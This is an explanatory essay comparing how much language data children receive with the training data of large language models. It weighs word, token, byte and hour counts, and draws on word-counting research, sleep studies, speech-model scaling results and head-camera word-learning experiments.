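# Choosing units for comparing human and machine training data

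## What the comparison asks and what a unit of data is

Children learn to talk within a few years, mostly from the people around them. A large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learns language from examples, but its corpus (the data it trains on) is far larger than anyone could read in a lifetime. Psychologists, linguists and AI researchers compare the two to find out why people need so little language and whether machines could learn from less. Any such comparison requires a unit for counting the data.

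Two well-known counts reach opposite conclusions. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank estimated that LLMs receive four or five orders of magnitude more language than children do, or 10,000 to 100,000 times as much.

In slides for a Harvard talk, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, credited a four-year-old with 50 times more data than an LLM (LeCun, 2024). In slides for a later lecture at Brown University, he credited the child with only about a fifth more (LeCun, 2026).

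Frank and LeCun could both be right, because Frank counts words of language and LeCun counts bytes arriving through the eyes. The harder problem is deciding which count is relevant to a given question.

### Tokens, bits and bytes

Engineers train an LLM by feeding it text and having it predict what comes next. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun explains that the network receives only the text to the left of the position it has to fill, and assigns a probability to every item in its dictionary. A program then compares this prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that continuation slightly more probable. This process repeats at each position in the corpus.

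The items in the dictionary are tokens. A token is often a whole word, but it can also be a punctuation mark or part of a word. For example, "unhelpful" might be split into "un", "help" and "ful". Engineers usually build the dictionary by running a program that finds frequent letter sequences. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), a study of fairly small models, used a dictionary of 8,192 items. A bigger dictionary generally cuts the same sentence into fewer pieces, so a token count depends partly on the model.

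Word counts avoid that problem. Researchers normally count the running words a child hears, so fifty uses of "the" add fifty words to the total, though they are all one word type.

Bits and bytes measure storage. A bit has two possible values, 0 or 1. Eight bits make a byte, which has 256 possible values, enough for one letter of plain English. The raw bytes of a data stream are its size in storage or transmission, before anyone removes repetition or noise. Bytes are useful for this comparison because they apply to anything, including text, sound, video and the signal in a nerve. They also have a serious drawback, which a single page of a book can show.

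Someone could type out a 300-word page, photograph it, or record themselves reading it aloud. The table uses ordinary settings for each method, with no compression.

| Form of the page | Arithmetic | Bytes | Multiple of the typed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed characters | 300 words × 6 characters, counting spaces | 1,800 | 1 |
| Telephone-quality recording | 120 seconds × 8,000 bytes | 960,000 | about 530 |
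| CD-quality recording, one channel | 120 seconds × 88,200 bytes | 10.6 million | about 5,900 |
| 12-megapixel colour photograph | 12 million pixels × 3 bytes | 36 million | 20,000 |

Every row contains the same words, but the photograph is more than four orders of magnitude larger than the typed text. That difference is about as large as the gap Frank reports between children and LLMs. Even switching between two recording settings changes the total elevenfold.

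Some of the additional bytes are useful. A recording carries the speaker's accent and mood, and a photograph shows the typeface and the grain of the paper. Someone learning to recognise voices would want the recording and have no use for the typed page. Which format is useful also depends on who is learning. A three-year-old can follow the story from the recording but gets nothing from the typed text, while an LLM that handles only text can use the typed version but not the recording.

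### Data that reached the learner, data it could use, data it kept

The amount of data a learner "had" can mean any of three quantities: everything that reached the learner, through the eyes and ears or through the training program; only the part that this learner could learn from; or what the learner still has afterwards, in its brain or in its parameters. These can differ enormously, and much of the confusion over children and LLMs comes from comparing one quantity for the child with a different one for the machine.

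In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how large the gap can be between the data that reaches a learner and the data it can use. They took 2,441 hours of video from head cameras worn by 48 children and paired each utterance with the frame nearest its midpoint. They then trained a model to match words with images. They tested it on words for 60 common objects by having it pick the matching photograph from a set of four, so guessing would score 25%.

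Their best model scored 81.6% when trained on the whole corpus. The researchers had a commercial AI model rate whether each utterance referred to something visible in its frame, and about 10% did. The model scored 88.8% when trained on that tenth alone. Removing that tenth from the corpus cut accuracy sharply, whereas removing an equally large share of the other pairs raised it slightly.

How much of a recording is usable depends on the learner and the test. In the same experiment, the other nine-tenths of the utterances didn't help the model name objects, but they did make it relate words more as an adult does. The 81.6% came from a model whose visual part had already trained on about 1.7 billion internet images. A version whose visual part had trained only on the children's video scored far lower on the same word-learning data.

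In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun himself argues that no system can predict video pixel by pixel, because too many of the details don't follow from anything in the input. He proposes a network that learns to discard whatever it can't predict. That may well be good engineering, but it fits poorly with a headline figure that counts every byte from the eye at full value.

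Children do not learn words at a fixed rate per word heard, and the rate changes even for the same child. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives the example of a toddler who may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, and a preschooler who may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank fitted a statistical model to vocabulary records from 1,841 children and found that a given amount of experience yields more learning as a child gets older. The language models he trained on child-directed speech showed no such acceleration.

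### What people want to find out

The most common reason to compare children with LLMs is to find out which is more sample efficient, meaning which achieves more with a given amount of data. This requires an ability that both can show, and if that ability is linguistic, words are the natural unit. Words are also practical, because researchers can train a model on about as many words as a child hears and test what it learns. *Baby Scale* (2026) did this with transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months of age. Compared with models trained on synthetic text, these models improved acceptably on grammar as they were given more text, but less well on word meaning and knowledge of the world, so a model's efficiency depends on which ability is tested.

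Counting words leaves out everything that comes with them, such as the cup a child may be holding when she hears "cup". *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* notes in passing that comparing a model's token count with a person's may mislead for this reason, and *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) treats its own comparison with children as accurate only to an order of magnitude. Frank's 2023 article lists sensory richness as one candidate explanation for the gap, alongside evolved knowledge and the social interaction in which children hear language. If sensory input explains much of the gap, a word count makes children look more efficient than they are, because it omits part of their data.

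LeCun asks instead whether text alone is enough to produce human-level intelligence. He told an audience at Brown that AI systems also need to learn from images, video, audio and scientific data (Brown University, 2026). Answering his question requires a unit that covers both sight and text, as bytes do, because most of what a child sees contains no words. But Lex Fridman objected on the podcast that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold much more information than a byte of vision. LeCun replied that language is only an approximate description of a much richer world.

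The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a later talk in which LeCun made the same case, and summarizes the child's video as redundant but dense with information about how the world works. If much of the video is redundant, its size in bytes can't support the argument. LeCun needs to show that vision contains things a learner can use and can't get from text, and usable information would be a better unit for that.

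The oldest dispute is over whether some knowledge of language is inborn. Many linguists hold that it must be, because children learn rules of grammar that the sentences they hear don't settle. This is the "poverty of the stimulus" argument. A standard example is that English-speaking children learn to turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" and not "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", though they may seldom hear a sentence that would rule out the wrong version. If a neural network with no built-in grammar learns the rule from the amount of language a child gets, the argument loses force.

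Here, data must be measured in words and strictly capped, because a model's success after training on trillions of words is weak evidence of what a child could learn from a tiny fraction of that. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) therefore built training sets of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words, with a large share of transcribed speech. So far the networks do only moderately well. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, reached 65% accuracy on that benchmark after 10 million words. On question formation, GPT-2 hardly beat chance with any corpus under 100 million words. By contrast, the review cites estimates that children process syntax much like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

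Even a total word count may be too coarse for this purpose. The argument depends on how often a child hears the few kinds of sentence that decide between two rules, and two corpora of equal length could differ widely in that. Bytes of visual input would hardly matter unless seeing what a sentence is about helps a child work out its grammar. Some people think it does, and in their view a test on text alone is unfair to the network.

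### The reference child

Turning a rate, such as words per hour or bytes per second, into a total requires a length of time. A convenient reference is a four-year-old who has been awake for about 4,000 hours a year, or 16,000 hours (57.6 million seconds) since birth. LeCun uses the same total and attributes it to developmental psychologists. Frank, Tan and colleagues also assume 4,000 hours a year, and call their conversion from training data to a child's age a first approximation. Frank's word-learning paper instead uses 12 waking hours a day, which comes to 4,380 hours a year and about 17,500 by the fourth birthday.

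Sleep research suggests that 16,000 waking hours is slightly low. *Normal sleep patterns in infants and children* (2012) pooled 34 studies and found that infants slept an average of 12.8 hours a day, and toddlers and preschoolers 11.9. According to Chaput, Gray and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the relationships between sleep duration and health indicators*, those averages cover children under two and children aged two to five, from a sample of 69,542 children in 18 countries. At those averages, a child is awake 11.2 hours a day for the first two years and 12.1 for the next two, or about 17,000 hours in all. Cohen, Reiter and Gileles‐Hillel (2024), in *Sleep‐related disorders in children*, put the first two years at 8,000 waking hours, close to the 8,200 that the pooled averages imply.

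Individual children vary more than the averages do. The pooled studies give a normal range of 9.7 to 15.9 hours of sleep a day for infants and 9.9 to 13.8 for the older group. A child who stayed at the top of these ranges for all four years would have been awake for about 13,400 hours, and one who stayed at the bottom for about 20,700. Few children would stay at either end that long, so these are outer limits.

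Sleep also varies by country. Mancz, Stores and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping patterns and parental perceptions of sleep in a community sample*, cite a survey in which children under three averaged 11.62 hours of sleep in Japan and 13.31 in New Zealand. Over three years, that difference adds up to about 1,850 waking hours. Nearly all these figures come from parents' reports, and parents don't always know when a child is lying awake.

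The reference figure is probably about 6% too low for an average child, and within 30% of the true value for almost any child. An error of that size is negligible when the gap is 10,000-fold. It matters more for LeCun's 2026 comparison, where the child receives only about a fifth more data than the LLM. On the same assumptions, a child at the top of the normal range for sleep would receive about as much data as the LLM.

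## Counting words and tokens

Every published total of the words a child hears is an estimate, because researchers have never transcribed everything a child hears in 16,000 waking hours. They record a sample, count the words in it and scale the count up to a month or a year.

### How researchers count a child's words

For decades, estimates of how many words children hear were often based on a single hour of recording. The psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley, whose figures from the 1990s still circulate, recorded 42 families for an hour a month each. A family may talk more than usual with a researcher in the room, and extrapolating from that hour to a year multiplies the excess.

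Many researchers now record whole days. The child wears a vest holding a small recorder, usually one from the commercial LENA system (Language ENvironment Analysis), which can run for up to 16 hours. LENA's software divides the audio into segments and labels each one as a woman, a man, the child wearing the vest, another child, overlapping voices, a television, noise or silence. It then estimates the number of words in the clear, nearby adult speech from the pattern of sounds, without recognising any words. This count leaves out other children, the television and overlapping voices.

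Automated word counts can have large errors. *Circumspection in using automated measures* (Lehet, Arjmandi and colleagues, 2020) compared LENA with human listeners on recordings from 23 families. The software correctly labelled 67% of the adult speech, yet its word counts averaged 47% too high. The listeners counted only the words they could make out, which may explain some of the excess. The largest systematic errors came when women spoke to children. Earlier work had found that LENA relies heavily on pitch and duration to tell speakers apart, and adults tend to raise their pitch when speaking to small children.

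Validation studies of word-counting software often report how well its counts correlate with the true counts, which can hide a consistent overcount or undercount. If the software doubled every count, the correlation would still be perfect. In *Shaping linguistic input in parent‐infant interactions*, for example, LENA's counts for five-minute clips correlated at 0.95 with counts made by hand, but averaged 157 words against 130, about a fifth too many. A high correlation is good evidence that the software can tell which homes are more talkative, but weaker evidence that its word counts are accurate.

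A word counter called ALICE had an average error rate 17 percentage points below LENA's on four collections of English recordings, according to *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025). But any program that confuses speakers can also create patterns that aren't there. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,638 15-second clips. Human annotators found no link between how often the recorded child vocalised and how often other children did, but LENA's labels gave a weak correlation of 0.07, and a rival program's gave 0.39.

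Errors like these matter a great deal when comparing two families, but much less when comparing humans with an LLM. If a count of 48 million words is 47% too high, the true figure is about 33 million. The gap between human and LLM training data is many thousands of times larger than that correction of 15 million words.

### Frank's upper and lower bounds

Frank's 2023 article estimates that children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month. The upper figure, which Frank calls a soft bound, draws partly on Emmanuel Dupoux's *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Frank cites Bergelson (2019), a study of North American babies, for the lower figure.

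Multiplication gives the totals, but literate adults have also read a great deal, and those words must be added. Frank assumes two or three books a week at 100,000 words each. The code for the article's graph, *Figure from Frank (2024) "Bridging the Data Gap"* (mcfrank, 2024), uses 250,000 words a week from the age of five, or 13 million a year.

| Age | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.8 million | 48 million |
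| 5 | 6 million | 60 million |
| 20, speech only | 24 million | 240 million |
| 20, with reading | – | 435 million |

For age 20, the article rounds its figures to 30 million, 200 million and 400 million. Reading nearly doubles the upper total, so anyone comparing an LLM with an adult has to say whether the adult reads. The four-year-old doesn't read, though adults may read aloud to her.

Other estimates mostly fall inside these bounds. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* lists 13 home studies of English-speaking families, with averages from 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour. Across 16,000 waking hours, those rates give 16 million to 44 million words. In the more recent word-learning paper, Frank used 24 million words of speech to children to approximate everything a three-year-old has heard. For adults, *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up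 Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* cites an average of about 350 million words by college age.

Individual children can fall outside the bounds, however. *Quantity and Diversity* (Montag, Jones and Smith, 2018) cites estimates of 2,000 to 50,000 words a day addressed to the child. Over four years, those rates would give 2.9 million and 73 million words. Probably few children stay at either extreme that long, and some of the underlying figures come from Hart and Risley's hour-long visits.

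### Speech to the child and speech around her

A recorder in a child's vest picks up other people's conversations as well as speech addressed to the child. Researchers must decide whether to count both, and in some communities this choice changes the word count about tenfold.

*Everyday language input and production in 1001 children from 6 continents* (Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2023), the largest recording study, pooled more than 40,000 hours of LENA recordings of children aged 2 to 48 months in 12 countries. It measured adult vocalisations per hour. These are bursts of speech rather than words, so the results can't be converted directly into a word total. Mothers' education didn't predict how much adult talk a child heard, and neither did the child's age, gender or number of languages. For every 100 extra adult vocalisations they heard an hour, children produced about 27 more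 of their own. This is a correlation, and it may arise simply because talkative parents have talkative children.

The finding about education surprised many readers because Hart and Risley had projected a 30-million-word gap between richer and poorer children by school age. The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Bergelson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which social class correlated at 0.34 with speech addressed to infants but only 0.09 with all the speech around them. They couldn't separate the two in their own study because software can't yet do so accurately enough.

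Human listeners can tell speech addressed to a child from other speech, and they find large differences between communities. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* cites a count of 605 utterances an hour addressed to toddlers in Chicago, against 55 in a Yucatec Mayan community in Mexico. Even where adults often talk to children, much of what a child hears is meant for someone else. *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* reports that children in every group it studied heard more speech between adults than speech addressed to them.

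*Children Learn Best From Their Peers* gives both quantities in minutes per hour for three small-scale societies. The table converts them to words by age four, assuming 150 words per minute of speech and 16,000 waking hours.

| Community | Minutes an hour to the child | Minutes an hour around the child | Words to the child by four | Words around the child by four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipibo-Konibo (Peru) | 3.9 | 16.3 | 9.4 million | 39 million |
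| Tseltal (Mexico) | 3.6 | 21.1 | 8.7 million | 51 million |
| Yélî Dnye (Papua New Guinea) | 3.1 | 35.9 | 7.5 million | 86 million |

These conversions are rough because the studies used somewhat different methods, people don't speak every language at 150 words a minute, and the rates come from samples of young children's days. Still, the Yélî children rank last of the three for speech addressed to them and first for speech around them. Counting only the speech addressed to them puts them near Frank's lower bound, while counting only the speech around them puts them well above the upper bound.

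There is a case for counting only the speech addressed to a child, and a case for counting all the speech the child hears. Several studies have found that speech addressed to a child predicts vocabulary better than overheard speech does, which suggests that it is easier to learn from. But Tseltal mothers carry their infants on their backs for most of the first year and seldom speak to them, and those infants still come to understand many words. They probably learn at least some of those words from conversations between other people.

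All speech within a child's earshot is a better match for an LLM's training data than only the speech addressed to the child. Almost nothing in a training corpus was written for the model, so the text is more like overheard conversation than like a parent naming a cup. Counting the whole corpus but only addressed speech would compare everything the model received with only the speech the child could most easily use.

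### Turning tokens into words and bytes

The token count for a machine's training data is exact because a program splits the corpus into tokens before training. The uncertainty comes from converting tokens into a unit that can also measure what a child receives.

Frank's code multiplies the number of tokens by 0.75 to get the number of words, a common rule of thumb for English prose. At six characters a word, including the space, each token is about 4.5 bytes of text.

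A token can also take up fewer bytes than the text it represents, because a computer can store it as its position in the model's dictionary. A dictionary of 8,192 items needs 13 bits for each position, and one of 200,000 items needs 18 bits, which fits into three bytes. At three bytes per token, a corpus of 30 trillion tokens takes up 90 trillion bytes, compared with about 135 trillion as English text. Anyone who quotes a corpus size in bytes should say which form they measured.

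Both conversions change with the language. The program that builds the dictionary usually starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs together most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words from languages that are rare in the sample stay split into several tokens. A sentence with the same meaning may then take several times as many tokens in Burmese as in English.

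Counting bytes has a separate problem, because the number of bytes per character depends on the script. In UTF-8, the standard encoding on the web, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a Devanagari or Chinese character three. So "water" takes 5 bytes in English, 8 in Russian (вода), 12 in Hindi (पानी) and 3 in Chinese (水).

Even word counts aren't directly comparable across languages. Turkish speakers say "in our houses" with the single word *evlerimizde*, and written Chinese has no spaces between words. A Turkish-speaking child could therefore hear as much said as an English-speaking child, but in fewer words. The safest comparison uses the same language for the human and the machine and counts words by the same rule.

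### How large training corpora have become

Frank's 2023 article gives 500 billion tokens for GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) and 1 trillion for Chinchilla (Google DeepMind, 2022). It also mentions a leaked figure of 3.6 trillion for one company's model. Meta later trained Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 (2025) on about 36 trillion. Many developers keep their figures secret, so 30 trillion tokens (3 × 10<sup>13</sup>) is a round number for a recent large corpus, not a measurement of any particular leading model.

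At 0.75 words a token, 30 trillion tokens make 22.5 trillion words. Dividing by the reference child's 48 million or 4.8 million words gives a ratio between roughly 500,000 and 5 million. The table shows the same calculation for the older corpora.

| Corpus | Tokens | Words | Ratio to a child at the upper bound | Ratio to a child at the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 500 billion | 375 billion | 7,800 | 78,000 |
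| Chinchilla | 1 trillion | 750 billion | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| Leaked figure | 3.6 trillion | 2.7 trillion | 56,000 | 560,000 |
| Recent large corpus | 30 trillion | 22.5 trillion | 470,000 | 4.7 million |

Every row uses the same estimate for the child, so the gap has grown thirtyfold since Chinchilla only because developers have used more text. For a literate 20-year-old who has encountered 400 million words, the gap is now a factor of about 56,000, whereas in 2023 Frank put it at three orders of magnitude or more for such adults.

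Figures in papers can lag behind this growth. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026) gives ranges of 10 million to 100 million words for children and 1 trillion to 10 trillion for many current LLMs, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 million. It cites two works from 2023 for those ranges, and 22.5 trillion words is more than twice its highest figure.

Some of the corpus arguably should not count. Python code isn't language in the way a four-year-old's conversations are, and Finnish text helps little in comparing a model with a child who hears only English. Meta described its data for Llama 3 as about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, and 8% multilingual text. With that mix, the general half of 30 trillion tokens would be 11 trillion words, giving a ratio between about 230,000 and 2.3 million.

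Web pages get copied many times, and developers usually filter out most of the copies before training. If half of the remaining general text were still copies, removing them would lower the ratio to about 120,000 to 1.2 million. But the child's total includes every repetition of phrases such as "put your shoes on", so removing repeats only from the corpus would bias the comparison in the machine's favour.

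Even after both deductions, the lower end of the ratio is above 100,000. The errors so far, in the recorders, the waking hours and the conversion from tokens, are each far too small to reverse the result.

### What a total of running words leaves out

A total of running words measures how much people spoke, but it is a poor measure of how varied their speech was. Montag and colleagues studied this using 6.5 million words of American speech to children under five, about a year's worth for a child who hears 20,000 words a day. "You" occurred about 309,000 times and "snowboard" once, and the most frequent 1% of word types made up 82% of all the words.

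New word types appear more and more slowly as the total number of words grows, which is called the Heaps–Herdan law. This makes the usual measure of variety, types divided by the total number of words, hard to interpret. Montag and colleagues simulated children who heard 2,000, 20,000 or 50,000 words a day, all drawn at random from the same collection. The child who heard the most words in a day had the lowest ratio of types to words, even though she heard the largest number of different words.

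The number of word types also depends on where the words come from. When Montag and colleagues took a fiftieth of the collection as unbroken conversation, it contained 25% fewer word types than a random sample of the same size, because people stay on a subject for a while. Adding the text of 100 picture books increased the total number of words by less than 1.5% but the number of word types by about 2.5%. When a fifth of the collection's word types were removed first, adding the same books increased the number of word types by more than 6%.

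The same law means that an LLM's lead in variety is far smaller than its lead in running words. Very roughly, the number of word types in English text grows with the square root of its length, so 500,000 times as many words would bring only about 700 times as many word types. The 700 shouldn't be taken literally, because the rule comes from much smaller collections and web text is full of names, misspellings and codes. But the rule suggests that most of the corpus's additional running words repeat earlier ones, though often in new combinations.

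Feng and Frank tested how variety in the training data affects learning when the word count is fixed. They trained small models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes. Each model predicted new speech from its own child's home better than speech from the other homes, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. Words missing from the model's training data, which can include names and household terms, made up only 6% of the test but accounted for about 95% of that advantage. They then trained models on 100,000 words drawn from as many as 18 children. Models trained on speech from more children predicted speech from the whole group better but showed no clear improvement on a grammar test.

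That result comes from very small models and corpora. If it holds more widely, a word count is a better unit for comparing grammar than for comparing vocabulary, because who produced the words matters less for grammar.

A word count omits the setting and gives every exposure to a word equal weight. Frank notes in the word-learning paper that exposures vary widely in how much a child can learn from them. A transcript also loses tone of voice, stress and pauses, which is one reason some researchers train models on recorded speech instead.

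The machine's total includes a lot of text unrelated to what a child learns. A large corpus holds the output of millions of writers on tax law, enzyme chemistry, football transfers and many other subjects. Spoken aloud at 150 words a minute, 22.5 trillion words would fill the waking hours of about 156,000 children from birth to age four. Four-year-olds are not tested on subjects like enzyme chemistry, so counting all of that text is misleading when the question is how well the model forms plurals.

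The ratio of 500,000 to 5 million therefore measures how much text developers chose to use, not how much a model needs to match a four-year-old at any particular task. An LLM will have learned to form plurals long before its training ends. To find out how much text that takes, researchers have to test the model at intervals during training or train one on a small corpus. Entrants to the BabyLM challenge do the latter, using at most 100 million words.

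### Questions a word count can answer

Words remain a good unit for asking whether people could learn language from so little data if they learned the way a given model does. Researchers can train a model on 48 million words and see what it fails to learn. If it fails at something nearly every four-year-old can do, the child must have had some other advantage. A 50% uncertainty in the child's total is tolerable here, because researchers can repeat the test with half or twice as many words.

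The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument survives too, provided that researchers also count how often the decisive kinds of sentence occur. Even the crude ratio helps answer the practical question of whether developers could use less text. A literate adult uses language fluently after perhaps 400 million words, so not every kind of learner needs trillions.

Word counts are much less useful for comparing experience of the world. A six-month-old who understands few words has still spent some 2,000 waking hours watching faces, grasping blankets and dropping spoons.

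## Counting hours of speech, video and play

Hours can measure experience that contains no words, so the time a child spends emptying a kitchen drawer counts as well as the time she spends being read to. Hours also suit experiments, because researchers can record part of a child's day, train a model on the recording and say how much of her life it covers.

The reference child has been awake for 16,000 hours by age four, and most recordings cover only a small part of a child's life. Deb Roy of MIT made an unusually complete set. According to *Wag the Dog*, an essay on digital literacy, he put cameras throughout his family's house and recorded his son for 8 to 10 hours a day for three years. The recordings cover about 10,000 hours of family life but total 90,000 hours of video, because many cameras ran at once. A total in hours can mean hours of recording or hours of a person's life, and here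 the first is nine times the second.

### How long a corpus would take to read

A text has no duration until someone reads it, so converting text into hours requires a reading speed. Suppose an adult reads 250 words a minute, a typical speed for silent reading, for eight hours every day. For a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, the steps are:

1. 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens × 0.75 words per token = 2.25 × 10<sup>13</sup> words
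2. 2.25 × 10<sup>13</sup> words ÷ 250 words a minute = 9 × 10<sup>10</sup> minutes, or 1.5 billion hours
3. 1.5 billion hours ÷ 8 hours a day = 187.5 million days
4. 187.5 million days ÷ 365 = about 514,000 years

The figure of half a million years makes it obvious that nobody could read the corpus, but it adds no evidence beyond the word count, which has only been divided by a few constants. The result depends on the assumed reading speed. Reading the same text aloud at 150 words a minute would take about 856,000 years. The figure also doesn't measure how long training took, because developers split the work among thousands of chips and finish in weeks or months.

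Dividing 1.5 billion hours by the child's 16,000 waking hours gives a ratio of about 94,000. Measured in words, the ratio was 470,000 for a child at Frank's upper bound, so switching to hours shrinks the gap fivefold without changing either learner's data. This happens because an hour of reading contains 15,000 words, while this child's average waking hour contains 3,000, and hours when nobody speaks to her or near her now count in full. For a child at the lower bound, who hears 300 words an hour, the same change of unit shrinks the gap fiftyfold.

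Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used a related unit, the "subjective second", in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the economy. It is roughly the amount of data a person would process in one second. At the reading speed above, that is about four words of text, so the corpus comes to 5.4 trillion subjective seconds, compared with 57.6 million real seconds for the child.

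Cotra used the unit to ask how much experience a learner needs before it can tell whether a change in its behaviour helped. A model predicting text gets this feedback at the next token, a fraction of a subjective second later, while someone learning to run a company may wait months. Two learners with equal hours of experience can therefore receive very different amounts of feedback.

### Learning language from sound

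Transcribing speech solves part of the problem children face when they learn their first words from sound. Speakers don't pause between most words, so a baby has to discover where one ends and the next begins, and that "cup" is the same word whether her father mumbles it or her sister shouts it. In a transcript, spaces separate the words, "cup" is always spelled the same way, and background noise and the speaker's tone of voice are gone.

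The person or software that transcribes a recording has already learned the language. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, transcribed about 500 hours of family recordings with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The first version of Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, more than 40 times the reference child's waking hours. A model trained on the transcripts benefits from those hours, but its total doesn't include them.

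Some researchers avoid the problem by training language models directly on sound. For *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) trained more than 50 such models. One network converted the audio into a sequence of codes, each standing for one of 500 kinds of sound. A second network learned to predict the next code, much as an LLM predicts the next token.

Their data totaled 160,000 hours of English speech, including audiobooks, talks and 72,000 hours of simple stories in a synthetic voice. That is ten times the reference child's waking hours, and nearly all of it is speech. At 150 words a minute, the data would contain about 1.4 billion words, 30 times as many as a four-year-old at Frank's upper bound has heard.

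The best of these models learned little grammar from the speech. Given a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, it assigned the higher probability to the grammatical one 61.3% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Pythia, a text model, scored 80.0%. The speech model did better on a test of staying on topic. It chose the right ending for a story over an ending from an unrelated story 78.0% of the time, compared with 97.5% for Pythia and 90.2% for people.

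Those scores aren't a fair comparison of sound and text, because Pythia had trained on about 300 billion tokens, perhaps 150 times as many words as the speech model. Cuervo and Marxer's estimates of how fast each kind of model improves are more informative. They found grammar scores rise as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.066 for text and 0.021 for speech. Because the first exponent is 3.14 times the second, a speech model would need 10<sup>3.14</sup>, or about 1,400, times as much compute to match the improvement a text model gets from 10 times as much. On the two story tests, the figures are about 36 and 500.

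The study allows a rough conversion from computing to hours of speech. It found that extra computing is best used to enlarge the model and the data equally, so the data should grow with the square root of the computing. On that basis, an improvement that takes three times as much text would take around 37 times as many hours of speech. Cuervo and Marxer warn that such extrapolations are optimistic, since scores level off as they approach their ceiling.

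Part of the trouble may be that sentences become very long when encoded as sound. In this dataset, a spoken word takes about seven or eight codes, compared with 1.3 tokens for a written one, and the models could take in only about a dozen sentences at a time. Cuervo and Marxer tried to shorten the sentences by merging common sequences of codes, but the models then did worse on the tests, which the researchers could not explain.

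Speech models have also learned far more so far from an hour of audiobooks than from an hour of recorded home life, though both count as one hour of data. In 2023, Marvin Lavechin and colleagues published BabySLM, a test of speech models that uses words and sentences typical of what children hear. Models trained on text did better than models trained on speech, and models trained on clean recordings did better than models trained on audio from recorders worn by children.

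### Word learning from head-camera video

Video adds what the child could see while people were talking. *SAYCam*, one of the main collections, has about 500 hours of video from headband cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Their parents recorded for an hour or two about once a week. A fisheye lens widened the camera's view from 47 by 36 degrees to 109 by 70. Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, trained vision models on this video without labels, and the models learned to represent high-level visual categories.

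In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues asked whether a model could learn words from recordings of what one child saw and heard. They used 61 hours of video from Sam, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Assuming 12 waking hours a day, this is about 1% of Sam's waking hours in that period. The recordings yielded 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

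Their model had one network for images and another for words. Training adjusted both so that a frame and the words spoken at that moment had similar representations, while mismatched frames and words had different ones. To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four frames from Sam's video. It chose the right frame 61.6% of the time across 22 concepts, compared with 25% for random guessing.

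When the researchers shuffled the recordings so that words no longer matched their frames, the score fell to 26.7%. The model must therefore have learned from what Sam saw as people spoke. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored only 66.7% on the same test, perhaps because some of the frames are hard for anyone to label.

The model did much worse on clean photographs of objects it hadn't seen, scoring 34.7% across 64 concepts. It got more than half the trials right for only 16 of them. According to Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, it was very good at "sand" and "car" but no better than chance at "hand" and "room". According to the paper, people mostly said "hand" when Sam was playing with sand, so the model associated the word with sand. The tests covered only nouns for things a camera can see, so they couldn't show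 whether the model had learned any verbs or grammar.

Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with about 500 hours of recordings from all three children, training a separate model on each child's recordings. On a new test of 41 concepts, the models scored 51%, 49% and 43%. In the recordings used to train the lowest-scoring model, the parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view, which the researchers hypothesize may explain its score.

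More hours from the same child helped only a little. The score on the 22 concepts was 56.9% with automatic transcripts of the original study's videos, and it rose to 63.2% with all of Sam's recordings, about 3.5 times as much data. Vong and Lake suggest that the extra videos may have shown more of the same scenes.

Frank and colleagues then used a much larger dataset, the 2,441 hours from 48 children described earlier. The tests in these studies differ, so their scores don't form a single learning curve.

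| Study | Hours of video | Test | Score (guessing = 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vong and colleagues | 61, one child | 22 concepts, frames from the child's video | 61.6% |
| Vong and colleagues | 61, one child | 64 concepts, new photographs | 34.7% |
| Vong and Lake | about 500, three children | 41 concepts, frames from each child's video | 51%, 49% and 43% |
| Frank and colleagues | 2,441, 48 children | 60 concepts, new photographs | 81.6% |

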